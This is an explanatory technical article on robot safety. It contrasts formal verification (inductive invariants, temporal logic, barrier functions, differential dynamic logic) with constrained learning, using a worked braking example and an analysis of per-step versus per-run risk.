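# Formal verification of robots against specifications that must always hold, compared with constrained learning

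## Robots, learned policies and specifications

Formal verification and constrained learning are two approaches to making robots safe. Formal verification uses a mathematical model of a robot and its surroundings to prove that every possible run of the model obeys a stated requirement at every moment. Constrained learning trains a robot's control program by trial and error to do its task well while keeping the expected penalty for unsafe events below a set limit.

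Verification came to robotics from computing, where engineers have used it to prove properties of processor designs, compilers and operating-system kernels. Constrained learning belongs to machine learning, which has taken over much of the work that hand-written controllers once did. A robot may now run on a neural network with billions of learned parameters. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that made these networks useful also makes it hard to establish that they are safe.

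### Sensing, deciding and moving

A robot repeatedly measures its surroundings with sensors, computes a command and carries it out with motors. The computer makes decisions at separate instants but the robot moves continuously, so between decisions it acts on old information. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore models a robot as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. The paper also assumes a maximum time between decisions, which covers sensor delay, computing time and actuator delay. Without that assumption no proof of safety could succeed, since the controller might never run.

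In this example, a wheeled robot drives straight towards a fixed obstacle at 1 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², and it chooses an action every 0.1 s. The numbers are illustrative, but the set-up follows the simplest case that Mitsch and colleagues verified.

The *state* of this system is whatever determines what can happen next, here the robot's position and speed and the obstacle's position. The robot has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image or a distance reading, which may be incomplete or wrong. An *action* is a command to the motors, here an acceleration between −2 and +1 m/s². A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action. It may be a few lines of code ("brake if the obstacle is closer than half a metre") or a large neural network. It may also involve chance, in which case it gives each action a probability and the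 robot draws one at random according to those probabilities.

A *run* is one sequence of states and actions, from the start until the robot stops operating. The same policy can produce many runs from the same starting point because of *disturbances*, which are influences on the run that the policy does not control. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists sensor noise, the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles or people as examples. For the wheeled robot, disturbances include a wet floor that weakens the brakes and a distance sensor that reads five centimetres too far.

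### How robots acquire their policies

Engineers used to derive most robot policies from equations of motion. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a shift from these analytical controllers to networks that learn the whole mapping from observations to actions. These networks learn in two main ways, and *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies, gives the objective for each.

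In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and record what the robot observed and which action the demonstrator took. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded data, where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy π assigns to the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the robot's instruction ℓ.

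Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot acts, usually in simulation at first, and receives a number called a reward at each step. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor, typically a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

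Both objectives are averages, which matters for safety because a rare collision may barely change them. Suppose the wheeled robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting the obstacle. If it collides in one run out of 10,000, its expected return falls by about 0.01. A slightly faster route could easily make up the difference, and ordinary reinforcement learning would then prefer the policy that takes it. Constrained learning addresses this by measuring unsafe events separately from the reward and setting a limit on them.

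The largest learned policies in use are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data, so that it can use what it learned about coffee cups, for example, to pick one up. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google system that wrote out robot actions as if they were words. Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot operation.

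Robot policies are usually trained by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP that combines demonstrations, expert corrections and the robot's own attempts, and trains the policy to distinguish actions that turned out better than expected from those that turned out worse. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate, but the robot still sometimes failed.

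These models are also slow. RT-2 produced between one and three decisions a second, and a later open model, OpenVLA, about six. Developers compensate by having the model output a chunk of future actions at once, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next chunk. This makes the motion smooth, but the robot may move some distance before a new observation can affect its actions.

### What a specification is

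As Mitsch and colleagues observe, a sentence like "the wheeled robot should not hit the obstacle" leaves room for interpretation. A reader could take it to permit a collision when the alternative is worse. A *specification* is a requirement precise enough that any given run either satisfies it or violates it. For the wheeled robot, the requirement is that **the robot never hits the obstacle**, meaning that the distance between them stays greater than zero at every instant of the run, including between decisions. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

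A specification classifies each of a robot's runs as acceptable or unacceptable, while a reward gives each run a score. A fast run with a light bump may therefore score higher than a slow run without one, but it still violates a specification that forbids collisions. A robot could satisfy that specification by never leaving its dock, which is why Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that a robot obeying their safety rules can still reach waypoints and get through intersections.

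To satisfy the requirement, the robot has to act well before it is in any visible trouble. A robot moving at speed v with brakes of strength b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 1 m/s with brakes of 2 m/s² this comes to 0.25 m. But suppose the robot is considering whether to speed up. Once it accelerates, it may not get another decision for 0.1 s. In that time it covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s, and from that speed it needs 0.3025 m to stop. It must therefore have more than 0.4075 m of clear space before it accelerates. Mitsch and colleagues give the general condition:

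distance > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the greatest acceleration and ε the longest gap between decisions.

If the robot accelerates when it is 0.35 m from the obstacle, a tenth of a second later it is 0.245 m away and can no longer avoid a collision. Even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 0.48 m/s. Under the same condition, a robot that made only two decisions a second, as a large vision-language-action model might, would need almost 1.19 m to accelerate safely, nearly three times the distance it needs when it decides every tenth of a second.

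### Training, testing, falsification and proof

People often confuse four activities that are relevant to whether a policy meets a specification. *Training* changes the policy, while the other three examine it without changing it.

Training may well produce a policy that never hits the obstacle. But success in training is measured as an average over the runs that occurred, which is not enough to identify the situations the policy would handle badly.

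*Testing* means running the finished policy on a sample of situations and counting the failures. A longer record without failures is stronger evidence of safety. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculated how long the record must be for self-driving cars to match the safety of New York's taxis. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had 7 critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If crashes arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t miles is e^(−λt). Driving 122.8 million test miles without a critical crash would therefore give only 60% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the taxis. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three times the taxis' average distance between critical crashes, or 400 million miles. Similarly, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the wheeled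 robot collides less than once in 1,000 hours must observe it for about 3,000 hours without a collision, and strictly speaking must start again if the policy changes.

Koopman and Wagner call these figures optimistic because they assume that the test conditions are representative of the conditions of use. This assumption is hard to meet for learned policies. Many developers test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) altered the tasks slightly. OpenVLA and π0, which had both scored above 90%, failed every time on one group of tasks when the objects were in new positions, and a newer model, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time. The follow-up benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), tested 17 policies and changed the conditions in the middle of the run, for instance by moving an object or blocking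 the camera. Success fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, and some models carried out the usual grasping motion after the object had been removed. The original scores were correct only for the original conditions. These experiments measured task completion, not accidents, but accident rates measured in testing have the same limitation.

*Falsification* is a deliberate search for a run that violates the specification. A search program chooses disturbances to make the policy fail, rather than drawing situations at random. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the wheeled robot's smallest distance to the obstacle. The program tries a combination of floor conditions and sensor errors, measures how near the robot came, and adjusts the combination to bring it nearer. Stanford AI Lab reports that such a search found failures of an adaptive cruise control system,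 which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The failures involved complicated manoeuvres by the lead vehicle that random sampling would rarely have produced. The method can treat the policy as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the size of the network hardly matters. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) recommend the approach for systems too complex to verify formally.

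One violating run, or *counterexample*, proves that the policy does not meet the specification. If a search finds none, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed the failures. Falsifiers also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe one, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question for the field how sure anyone can be of a system when no failure has been found.

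Formal verification aims to prove that no run violates the specification. The proof uses symbols instead of checking runs one at a time, so a single argument can cover every speed between zero and any maximum, every permitted choice of action and every disturbance in the model, even if that means infinitely many runs. Mitsch and colleagues contrast this with testing and simulation, which can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. Verification can show that the model has no bugs, but it cannot show that the model is realistic. If the model assumes that the robot can brake at 2 m/s² but a wet floor reduces its braking, the robot may crash even though the proof is valid.

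Verification is also the hardest of the four to apply to a modern policy. Manganaris and colleagues find that many current tools accept only fairly small networks of a simple type, and that methods that follow all possible motions of the robot and network together have succeeded mostly on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Work on verifying the architectures behind vision-language-action models has begun, but the tools still largely cannot analyze these models. The policies most in need of a proof are therefore currently the least likely to have one. This partly explains the appeal of constrained learning, which places few demands on the form of the network.

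A verifier would describe the wheeled robot's motion, brakes and policy for choosing actions mathematically, and try to prove that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero in every run the description allows. A constrained learner would let the robot drive through many simulated runs, assign a penalty to each collision, and adjust the policy until the robot reached its goal as quickly as possible while keeping the expected penalty within a set limit.

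Suppose a robot developed with either formal verification or constrained learning makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If each decision carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, the chance of a collision in that hour would be about 3.5%, so even very rare errors matter. What does each approach justify us in believing about the robot's next hour of operation?

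## What it means for a specification to hold at all times

"The robot never hits the obstacle" is a claim about whole runs. To prove it, one must first specify which runs, which moments and how much time it covers. Computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for this in the 1970s and 1980s, while studying programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems.

### Safety and liveness

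Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties a programmer must prove into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, for example that the wheeled robot never hits the obstacle. A *liveness property* states that something must happen, for example that the wheeled robot eventually reaches its goal.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a run in P. It is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P.

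A recording that ends in a collision therefore proves that the robot violated its safety property, whatever happened afterwards. But no recording, however long, can prove that a robot will never reach its goal, since it might arrive a minute later. Adding a deadline turns reaching the goal into a safety property. If the robot must arrive within 60 seconds, a recording of the first 60 seconds without an arrival proves a violation.

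Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The robot stays below walking pace until it leaves the corridor" forbids the robot to speed up before it leaves, and also requires it to leave eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful because the two need different proofs. Safety needs an invariant, and liveness needs an argument that the system cannot put off the required event for ever.

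### Temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about programs in a logic of time. He defined invariance as a property holding "throughout all states of all possible execution sequences", and eventuality as a guarantee that one situation will follow another. He focused mainly on computer programs, but noted that the framework also applies to programs that drive robots, as long as the system changes in discrete steps. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), the notation developed from this work, has three main operators.

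| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always x | □x | x holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually x | ◇x | x holds now or at some later moment |
| x until y | x U y | y holds at some moment, and x holds at every moment before it |

The operators can be nested. □◇x means that x is true infinitely often, while ◇□x means that x eventually becomes true and stays true. A statement that no operator applies to refers only to the first moment of the run, so brackets are important for showing which statements an operator covers.

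Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with a robot in an office building. It has to keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once, and stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy. They print the conference-room clause as

□ C_busy ⇒ ¬C

where C_busy means that the room is busy, C that the robot is in it, ⇒ "implies" and ¬ "not". By the usual convention, □ applies only to the symbol straight after it. The clause then means "if the room is busy at every moment, the robot is not in it at the first moment". Their caption describes a different requirement, that the robot never visits the room when it is busy, which needs brackets:

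□ (C_busy ⇒ ¬C)

Suppose the conference room is busy all day, and the robot starts in the storage room and drives into the meeting ten minutes later. This run violates the bracketed clause but satisfies the printed one, because the robot was elsewhere at the first moment. If the robot instead starts in the middle of a meeting that ends an hour later, the run also satisfies the printed clause, because the room was not *always* busy. A run violates the printed clause only if the robot starts in the conference room and the room stays busy forever. No finite part of a run can show that the room stays busy forever, so the clause that the survey labels "Safety" is, as printed, a liveness property.

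The survey's example run does not reveal the error, because the room is busy at every moment listed and the robot is never in it, which satisfies both versions of the clause. But a verifier given the printed clause could correctly prove that a robot satisfies it even if the robot interrupts every meeting.

Experts often make such mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Both groups made similar errors, such as misreading which symbols an operator covers and leaving out an "always" they had taken for granted. Most errors arose in translating English into LTL, as engineers do when they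 write specifications.

### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

LTL applies to statements that are true or false at separate moments. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends it to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed, and adds time bounds to the operators. The formula □[0,60] (d > 0.1) requires the distance d to stay above 0.1 m for the first 60 seconds. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) calls a formula *bounded-time* if all its operators have such bounds. A finite recording is then enough to determine whether the run satisfied the formula.

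STL also gives each run a score, called its *robustness*, which measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula. The score of a simple comparison is its margin. In an example from *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), the score of x − 3 > 0 is x − 3. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

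If the wheeled robot's closest approach in the first minute is 0.15 m, its run scores 0.05 on the formula above. If the closest approach is 0.04 m, the run scores −0.06. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive score implies that the run satisfies the formula and a negative score implies that it violates it. A score of exactly zero doesn't show which is the case. Because "always" takes a minimum, an hour of wide clearance cannot offset one moment of contact, as it could if the score were an average. A falsifier can use the score to measure how close a run came to failure.

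### Every moment, run, start and disturbance

A formula such as □(d > 0) is true or false of one run, but a claim that the robot is safe at all times covers many runs. Mitsch and colleagues write their theorems in the form F → [α]G, which means that every execution of the model α from a state where F is true leads to a state where G is true.

A specification that holds at all times covers every moment, including those between the robot's decisions. A simulator that checked for collisions only ten times a second could record the wheeled robot 5 cm in front of a thin pole at one check and 5 cm beyond it at the next. Every recorded distance would be positive, although the robot had driven through the pole. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this by letting the continuous motion in their model stop after any length of time up to the longest gap between decisions, so the theorem applies to each instant.

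The proof also covers every run that the model permits. The robot in the model may brake at any time and accelerate whenever it has enough room, so these runs include erratic sequences of braking and accelerating that no sensible planner would choose.

The engineer has to choose limits on the starting states and the disturbances. If a slippery floor may halve the wheeled robot's braking, Mitsch and colleagues' model requires 0.71 m of clear space before the robot accelerates, instead of 0.4075 m. The proof then covers more conditions, but the robot has to be more cautious. How likely the slippery floor is makes no difference, because the specification must hold for every disturbance within the limits, however rare.

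### Risk per step and risk per run

Engineers who find this too strict may require only that a violation be unlikely. They then have to decide whether the limit on risk applies to each step or to the whole run. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) gives the exact relation between the two:

P(safe for N steps) = P(safe at step 1) × P(safe at step 2, given safe so far) × … × P(safe at step N, given safe so far)

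Suppose the wheeled robot has a 0.0001 chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing an hour of 36,000 steps without a violation is 0.9999^36,000, or about 0.027, so **the chance of a violation within the hour is about 97%**. Half of such robots would have a violation in the first 12 minutes. To bring the risk for the hour down to 0.0001, the risk per step would have to be about 3 in a billion.

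The result depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose one robot in 10,000 leaves the factory with a faulty sensor that makes it violate the specification at every step, and the others never violate it. For a robot picked at random, the risk is again 0.0001 at any given step, but it is also only 0.0001 over the whole hour. By itself, a limit on the risk at each step therefore barely constrains the risk over the whole run.

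*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) argues that a limit on risk over the whole mission is often more meaningful than limits on single steps, which are easier to handle because they do not involve probabilities over entire trajectories. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* warns that if a planner overestimates the risk along its route, it may find no acceptable plan and the robot may freeze. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which plans motions for a robot arm, counts a trajectory as unsafe once it has a collision, even if every other step is safe.

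A specification that must always hold is incompatible with any constant risk of violation per step, however small. If the risk is p at every step, the chance of completing n steps without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. The chance of never violating the specification can stay above zero only if the risk shrinks fast enough that its sum over all future steps is finite, as it might for a robot that parks and switches itself off.

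### Random disturbances without a limit

This becomes a practical problem when a model includes noise with no maximum size. The normal distribution, the usual model of sensor error, gives some probability to errors of any size. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), potentially unbounded disturbances arise naturally when a robot builds a map while locating itself on it, or estimates its position with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with predictions.

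Suppose the wheeled robot's distance readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the robot keeps a margin of 10 cm. A reading overstates the distance by more than the margin about 3 times in 10 million. At ten independent readings a second, that happens about once every 100 hours. With a margin of 12 cm, it happens about once every three years of continuous operation, and no finite margin rules it out entirely.

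*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will leave a *bounded* set with probability 1. This holds if, from anywhere in the set, one large jolt has at least some fixed probability of throwing the robot out, because such a jolt will then happen sooner or later. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, make the broader claim that with such noise the probability of entering any unsafe region over unlimited time is trivially 1. This is too strong as a general rule, because a robot that keeps driving away from an obstacle runs a smaller risk with each step and may well never hit it.

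One response is to require safety only for a limited time. Mathiesen and colleagues define safety as the probability that the system stays in the safe set at every step up to a chosen number H, from the worst permitted start. This definition covers every permitted start and every step up to H, but it allows some runs to be unsafe. For one vehicle model, they certified a probability of at least 87%.

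The other response is to limit the disturbances. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) studied random disturbances that stay within known bounds but can come arbitrarily close to any value inside them. They proved that a system has a positive chance, however small, of staying in a closed and bounded safe set for ever from at least one starting state if and only if the set contains a region that no permitted disturbance can make the system leave. Without such a region, from every state some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set, and given unlimited time one of these sequences will occur.

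### Hard cases

If a person walks into a stationary robot, the distance between them falls to zero, which violates the requirement that it stay positive. No policy could prevent this if people can move freely. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also use a weaker requirement called *passive safety*, which requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. A robot that meets this requirement can collide with something only while it is stationary.

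Passive safety still demands a good deal of the robot, which must be able to stop before an approaching person reaches it. For that it needs an upper limit V on the person's speed. The distance it needs before accelerating becomes

distance > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest gap between decisions. With people walking at up to 1.5 m/s, the wheeled robot needs about 1.38 m, more than three times what it needs for a fixed obstacle.

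A passively safe robot may still stop abruptly in front of someone who has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* rules this out by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If a person needs half a second to react and then slows down at 1.5 m/s², this adds 1.5 m to the required distance. It guarantees only that the person *can* avoid the collision. If they choose not to, Mitsch and colleagues blame the person and still count the robot as safe.

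A robot that never moves is passively safe whatever happens around it, because passive safety restricts only moving robots. A safety property without a deadline cannot require anything to happen, so this is not a flaw in the definition. Requiring the robot to reach a goal takes a liveness property, and it matters whether that property covers every run or only some. Mitsch and colleagues proved that *at least one* run of their model reaches the waypoint and that no run overshoots it. They could not prove that *every* run arrives, because the model allows the robot to brake at any time and so to stay where it is for ever. Whether the robot arrives depends on the policy that chooses among the permitted actions.

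At 1 m/s and 0.2 m from the obstacle, the wheeled robot has not yet violated anything, but it needs 0.25 m to stop. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) calls this an *inevitable collision state*, because the robot will collide whatever it does. If "every start" included such states, no policy could meet the specification. Mitsch and colleagues' theorem for fixed obstacles therefore applies only to robots that start with more clear space than their stopping distance, v²/2b. If a person steers the robot to within 0.2 m of a wall at full speed and then hands over control, the theorem does not apply.

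## Proving that a property holds for ever: invariants and barrier functions

Verifiers use induction, the method mathematicians use to prove statements about all whole numbers, because they cannot check an unlimited number of steps one by one. If a condition holds when the robot starts, and one round of deciding and moving can never break it, then it holds after one round, after two, and so on for any number of rounds.

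### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* is a condition on the state that meets three requirements:

- It holds in every permitted starting state.
- Every step preserves it. From any state that satisfies it, every permitted action and disturbance leads to another state that satisfies it.
- It excludes every unsafe state.

Suppose the wheeled robot starts with enough room and accelerates only when that is safe. Then the specification d > 0, where d is the distance to the obstacle, holds at every moment of every run, but it is not inductive. At 1 m/s and 5 cm from the obstacle, the robot satisfies d > 0, but even with full braking it would travel 9 cm in the next 0.1 s. Under the assumptions above, the robot never reaches this state. But the proof that a step preserves the invariant cannot use the robot's earlier motion, so the invariant itself has to exclude such states.

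Mitsch and colleagues therefore strengthened the property to

d > v²/2b

where v is the robot's speed and b its braking. The robot must always have more clear space than it needs to stop. At 1 m/s this means more than 0.25 m, which excludes the troublesome state. The new condition also implies the old one, because v²/2b is never negative.

Some stronger conditions fail because the robot cannot maintain them. "The robot is always more than 1 m from the obstacle" also rules out collisions, but a robot approaching at 1 m/s from 1.01 m away will soon violate it, even if it brakes as hard as it can. Finding a condition that is strong enough to exclude collisions but weak enough for the robot to maintain is usually the creative part of the proof. In Mitsch and colleagues' work, the software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

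The strict inequality also matters, because a robot with exactly v²/2b of clear space comes to rest touching the obstacle. The invariant d ≥ v²/2b is therefore enough only if the specification permits contact at zero speed.

### The braking example in full

The robot's *margin*, d − v²/2b, is the space that would be left if it braked fully from now on. The invariant requires the margin to stay above zero. In Mitsch and colleagues' simplest model, the robot has three choices, each of which must be proved to preserve the invariant.

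If the robot brakes, then after time t its speed is v − bt and its distance is d − vt + bt²/2. Its stopping distance is now

(v − bt)²/2b = v²/2b − vt + bt²/2

Distance and stopping distance have changed by the same amount, so the margin is unchanged. If the robot stays stationary, nothing changes.

If the robot accelerates at A, then after time t its speed is v + At and its distance is d − vt − At²/2. To preserve the invariant it needs

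d − vt − At²/2 > (v + At)²/2b

The right-hand side expands to v²/2b + (A/b)(vt + At²/2). Collecting the terms gives

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt)

The right-hand side grows with t, so the end of the period is the hardest moment, and a robot that meets the condition there meets it at every earlier instant as well. Replacing t with ε, the longest gap between decisions, gives the acceleration rule from the first section. With v = 1, b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires

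d > 0.25 + 1.5 × (0.005 + 0.1) = 0.4075 m

A hand calculation confirms this. Suppose the robot starts 0.41 m from the obstacle and accelerates for one period. It would then need more than 0.475 m of room to accelerate again. It does not have that much, so it brakes.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, starts accelerating | 1.00 | 0.4100 | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |
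| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.3588 | 0.2756 | 0.0831 |
| 0.10, starts braking | 1.10 | 0.3050 | 0.3025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.2050 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.65, stops | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The robot stops 2.5 mm from the obstacle because it started 2.5 mm farther away than the required 0.4075 m. If it had started 0.40 m away, the same choice would have led to a collision at about 0.17 m/s.

This model is crude because it makes a moving robot brake fully whenever it has less than 0.4075 m of space. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which the robot may choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and a replaces A in the rule. At 1 m/s, the wheeled robot may then hold its speed if it has more than 0.35 m, and brake at only 1 m/s² if it has more than 0.2975 m. A robot that would stop before the period ends needs a separate formula, because this one would give it a negative speed.

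Engineers can also use the rule to choose a robot's hardware or its speed. If the wheeled robot made a decision every 0.05 s, it would need only 0.33 m to accelerate. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that it could then drive at up to 2.08 m/s along a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, but only up to 0.85 m/s through a doorway with 0.25 m.

### Barrier functions

The argument so far divides time into rounds. Continuous motion has no smallest step, so a proof about it uses rates of change instead. The idea goes back to a 1942 paper by the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024).

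Suppose a function h of the state is non-negative in a set of safe states and negative outside it. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states Nagumo's theorem, that a system starting in the set stays there if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. h would have to pass through zero to become negative, and this condition prevents it from decreasing there.

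The theorem needs some technical conditions, including that the equations of motion have a unique solution from each starting state and that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. The gradient condition excludes cases such as h = −x³ with x increasing steadily, where the rate of change of h is zero when x = 0 but h becomes negative immediately afterwards.

A *barrier function* usually has to satisfy a condition that avoids this problem by applying throughout the safe set:

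- h ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h < 0 in every unsafe state.
- dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some positive constant α.

The last condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. To see why this is enough, consider the quantity h·e^(αt). Its rate of change is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes non-negative. The quantity therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

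h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If h starts above zero, it stays above zero for ever, although it may come as close to zero as it likes.

For the wheeled robot, the margin can serve as h. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration, so the condition on the rate becomes

v(1 + a/b) ≤ α(d − v²/2b)

With α = 2 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 1 m from the obstacle. At 0.75 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 0.5 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 m it must brake fully.

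Earlier versions of the method were stricter. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the original barrier certificates prevented a system from leaving the safe set or any smaller set on which h exceeds some level. For the wheeled robot, h could then never fall, and the robot would have to brake fully whenever it moved.

The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function because its rate of change is −v, which the robot cannot change instantly. At the boundary, a moving robot therefore has no action that keeps d from falling. The invariant d > 0 failed for the same reason, and the same term, v²/2b, fixes the problem. When a robot's motors are too weak to keep it inside a proposed safe set, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* intersects the set with further sets until the robot can stay inside the result.

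A barrier function for continuous motion also assumes that the robot can adjust its action at every instant. With α = 15, the condition would let the wheeled robot accelerate at 1 m/s² from 0.35 m away. As the first section showed, a robot that does this will crash if it cannot change its action for 0.1 s. The proof for a robot with an onboard computer therefore has to include the delay between decisions, as the braking derivation does.

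### Learned barrier functions

An engineer may not be able to write down a barrier function for a robot with many joints or complicated aerodynamics. One alternative is to train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The training program samples states, checks the three conditions at each, and adjusts the network to reduce the violations. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) cites work that enforces the conditions only in this way, as penalties over sampled states.

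A network that satisfies the conditions at every sampled state may still violate them at states in between. If the conditions fail in one ten-millionth of the state space, a million random samples would miss the failure about 90% of the time. Even a region this small can pose a large risk, because the robot's motion may carry many runs into it. Once a run has passed through the region, the induction no longer guarantees that the property will hold.

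A *solver* is a program that looks for a state anywhere in the continuous region at which a condition fails. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If the solver proves that no violating state exists, the network is a valid barrier function for the model. Otherwise the solver returns a violating state as a counterexample. The training program adds it to its data, retrains the network and submits it to the solver again. This cycle may repeat many times, and it may never produce a valid function.

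The choice of solver affects which errors are possible. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses Z3, which handles only polynomials, and dReal, which also handles sines and exponentials. dReal always finds a counterexample if one exists, so it never accepts an invalid barrier function. Because it works to a small tolerance, however, it may report a false counterexample and reject a valid barrier function.

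The solver's result doesn't depend on where a candidate function came from, so the source doesn't need to be trustworthy. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose these functions and checks them with SMT solvers or with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Checking is the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods rely heavily on SMT solvers, whose running time grows exponentially, so these methods work poorly on deep networks. A barrier function may be a much smaller network than the policy it certifies, but if the policy is also a network, the solver has to check both together.

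### Theorem proving for computation and motion

The braking proof combined a program's decisions with equations of motion. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a formal language for such combinations. It describes the robot and its surroundings as a *hybrid program*, in which some lines are ordinary computer instructions and others are differential equations.

In this notation, x := 3 sets x to 3, and x := ∗ sets it to any value at all. The test ?F lets a run continue only if F is true. A semicolon puts one action after another, ∪ offers a choice, and an asterisk after a bracket repeats its contents any number of times. The braking example becomes

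d > v²/2b ∧ v ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d > 0

with

control = a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)

motion = t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

where *safe* stands for the acceleration rule and a prime marks a rate of change. The part after & says that the motion may last at most ε and that braking cannot make the robot reverse. As in the previous section, the square brackets cover every execution, so the formula states that a robot that starts with more than its stopping distance never hits the obstacle.

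A proof replaces the loop with the three requirements on an invariant. Fulton and Platzer give a simpler example in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, a car that can only accelerate or coast and so never has a negative speed. The specification for this car, v ≥ 0, is already inductive. The proof for the braking example needs the stronger invariant.

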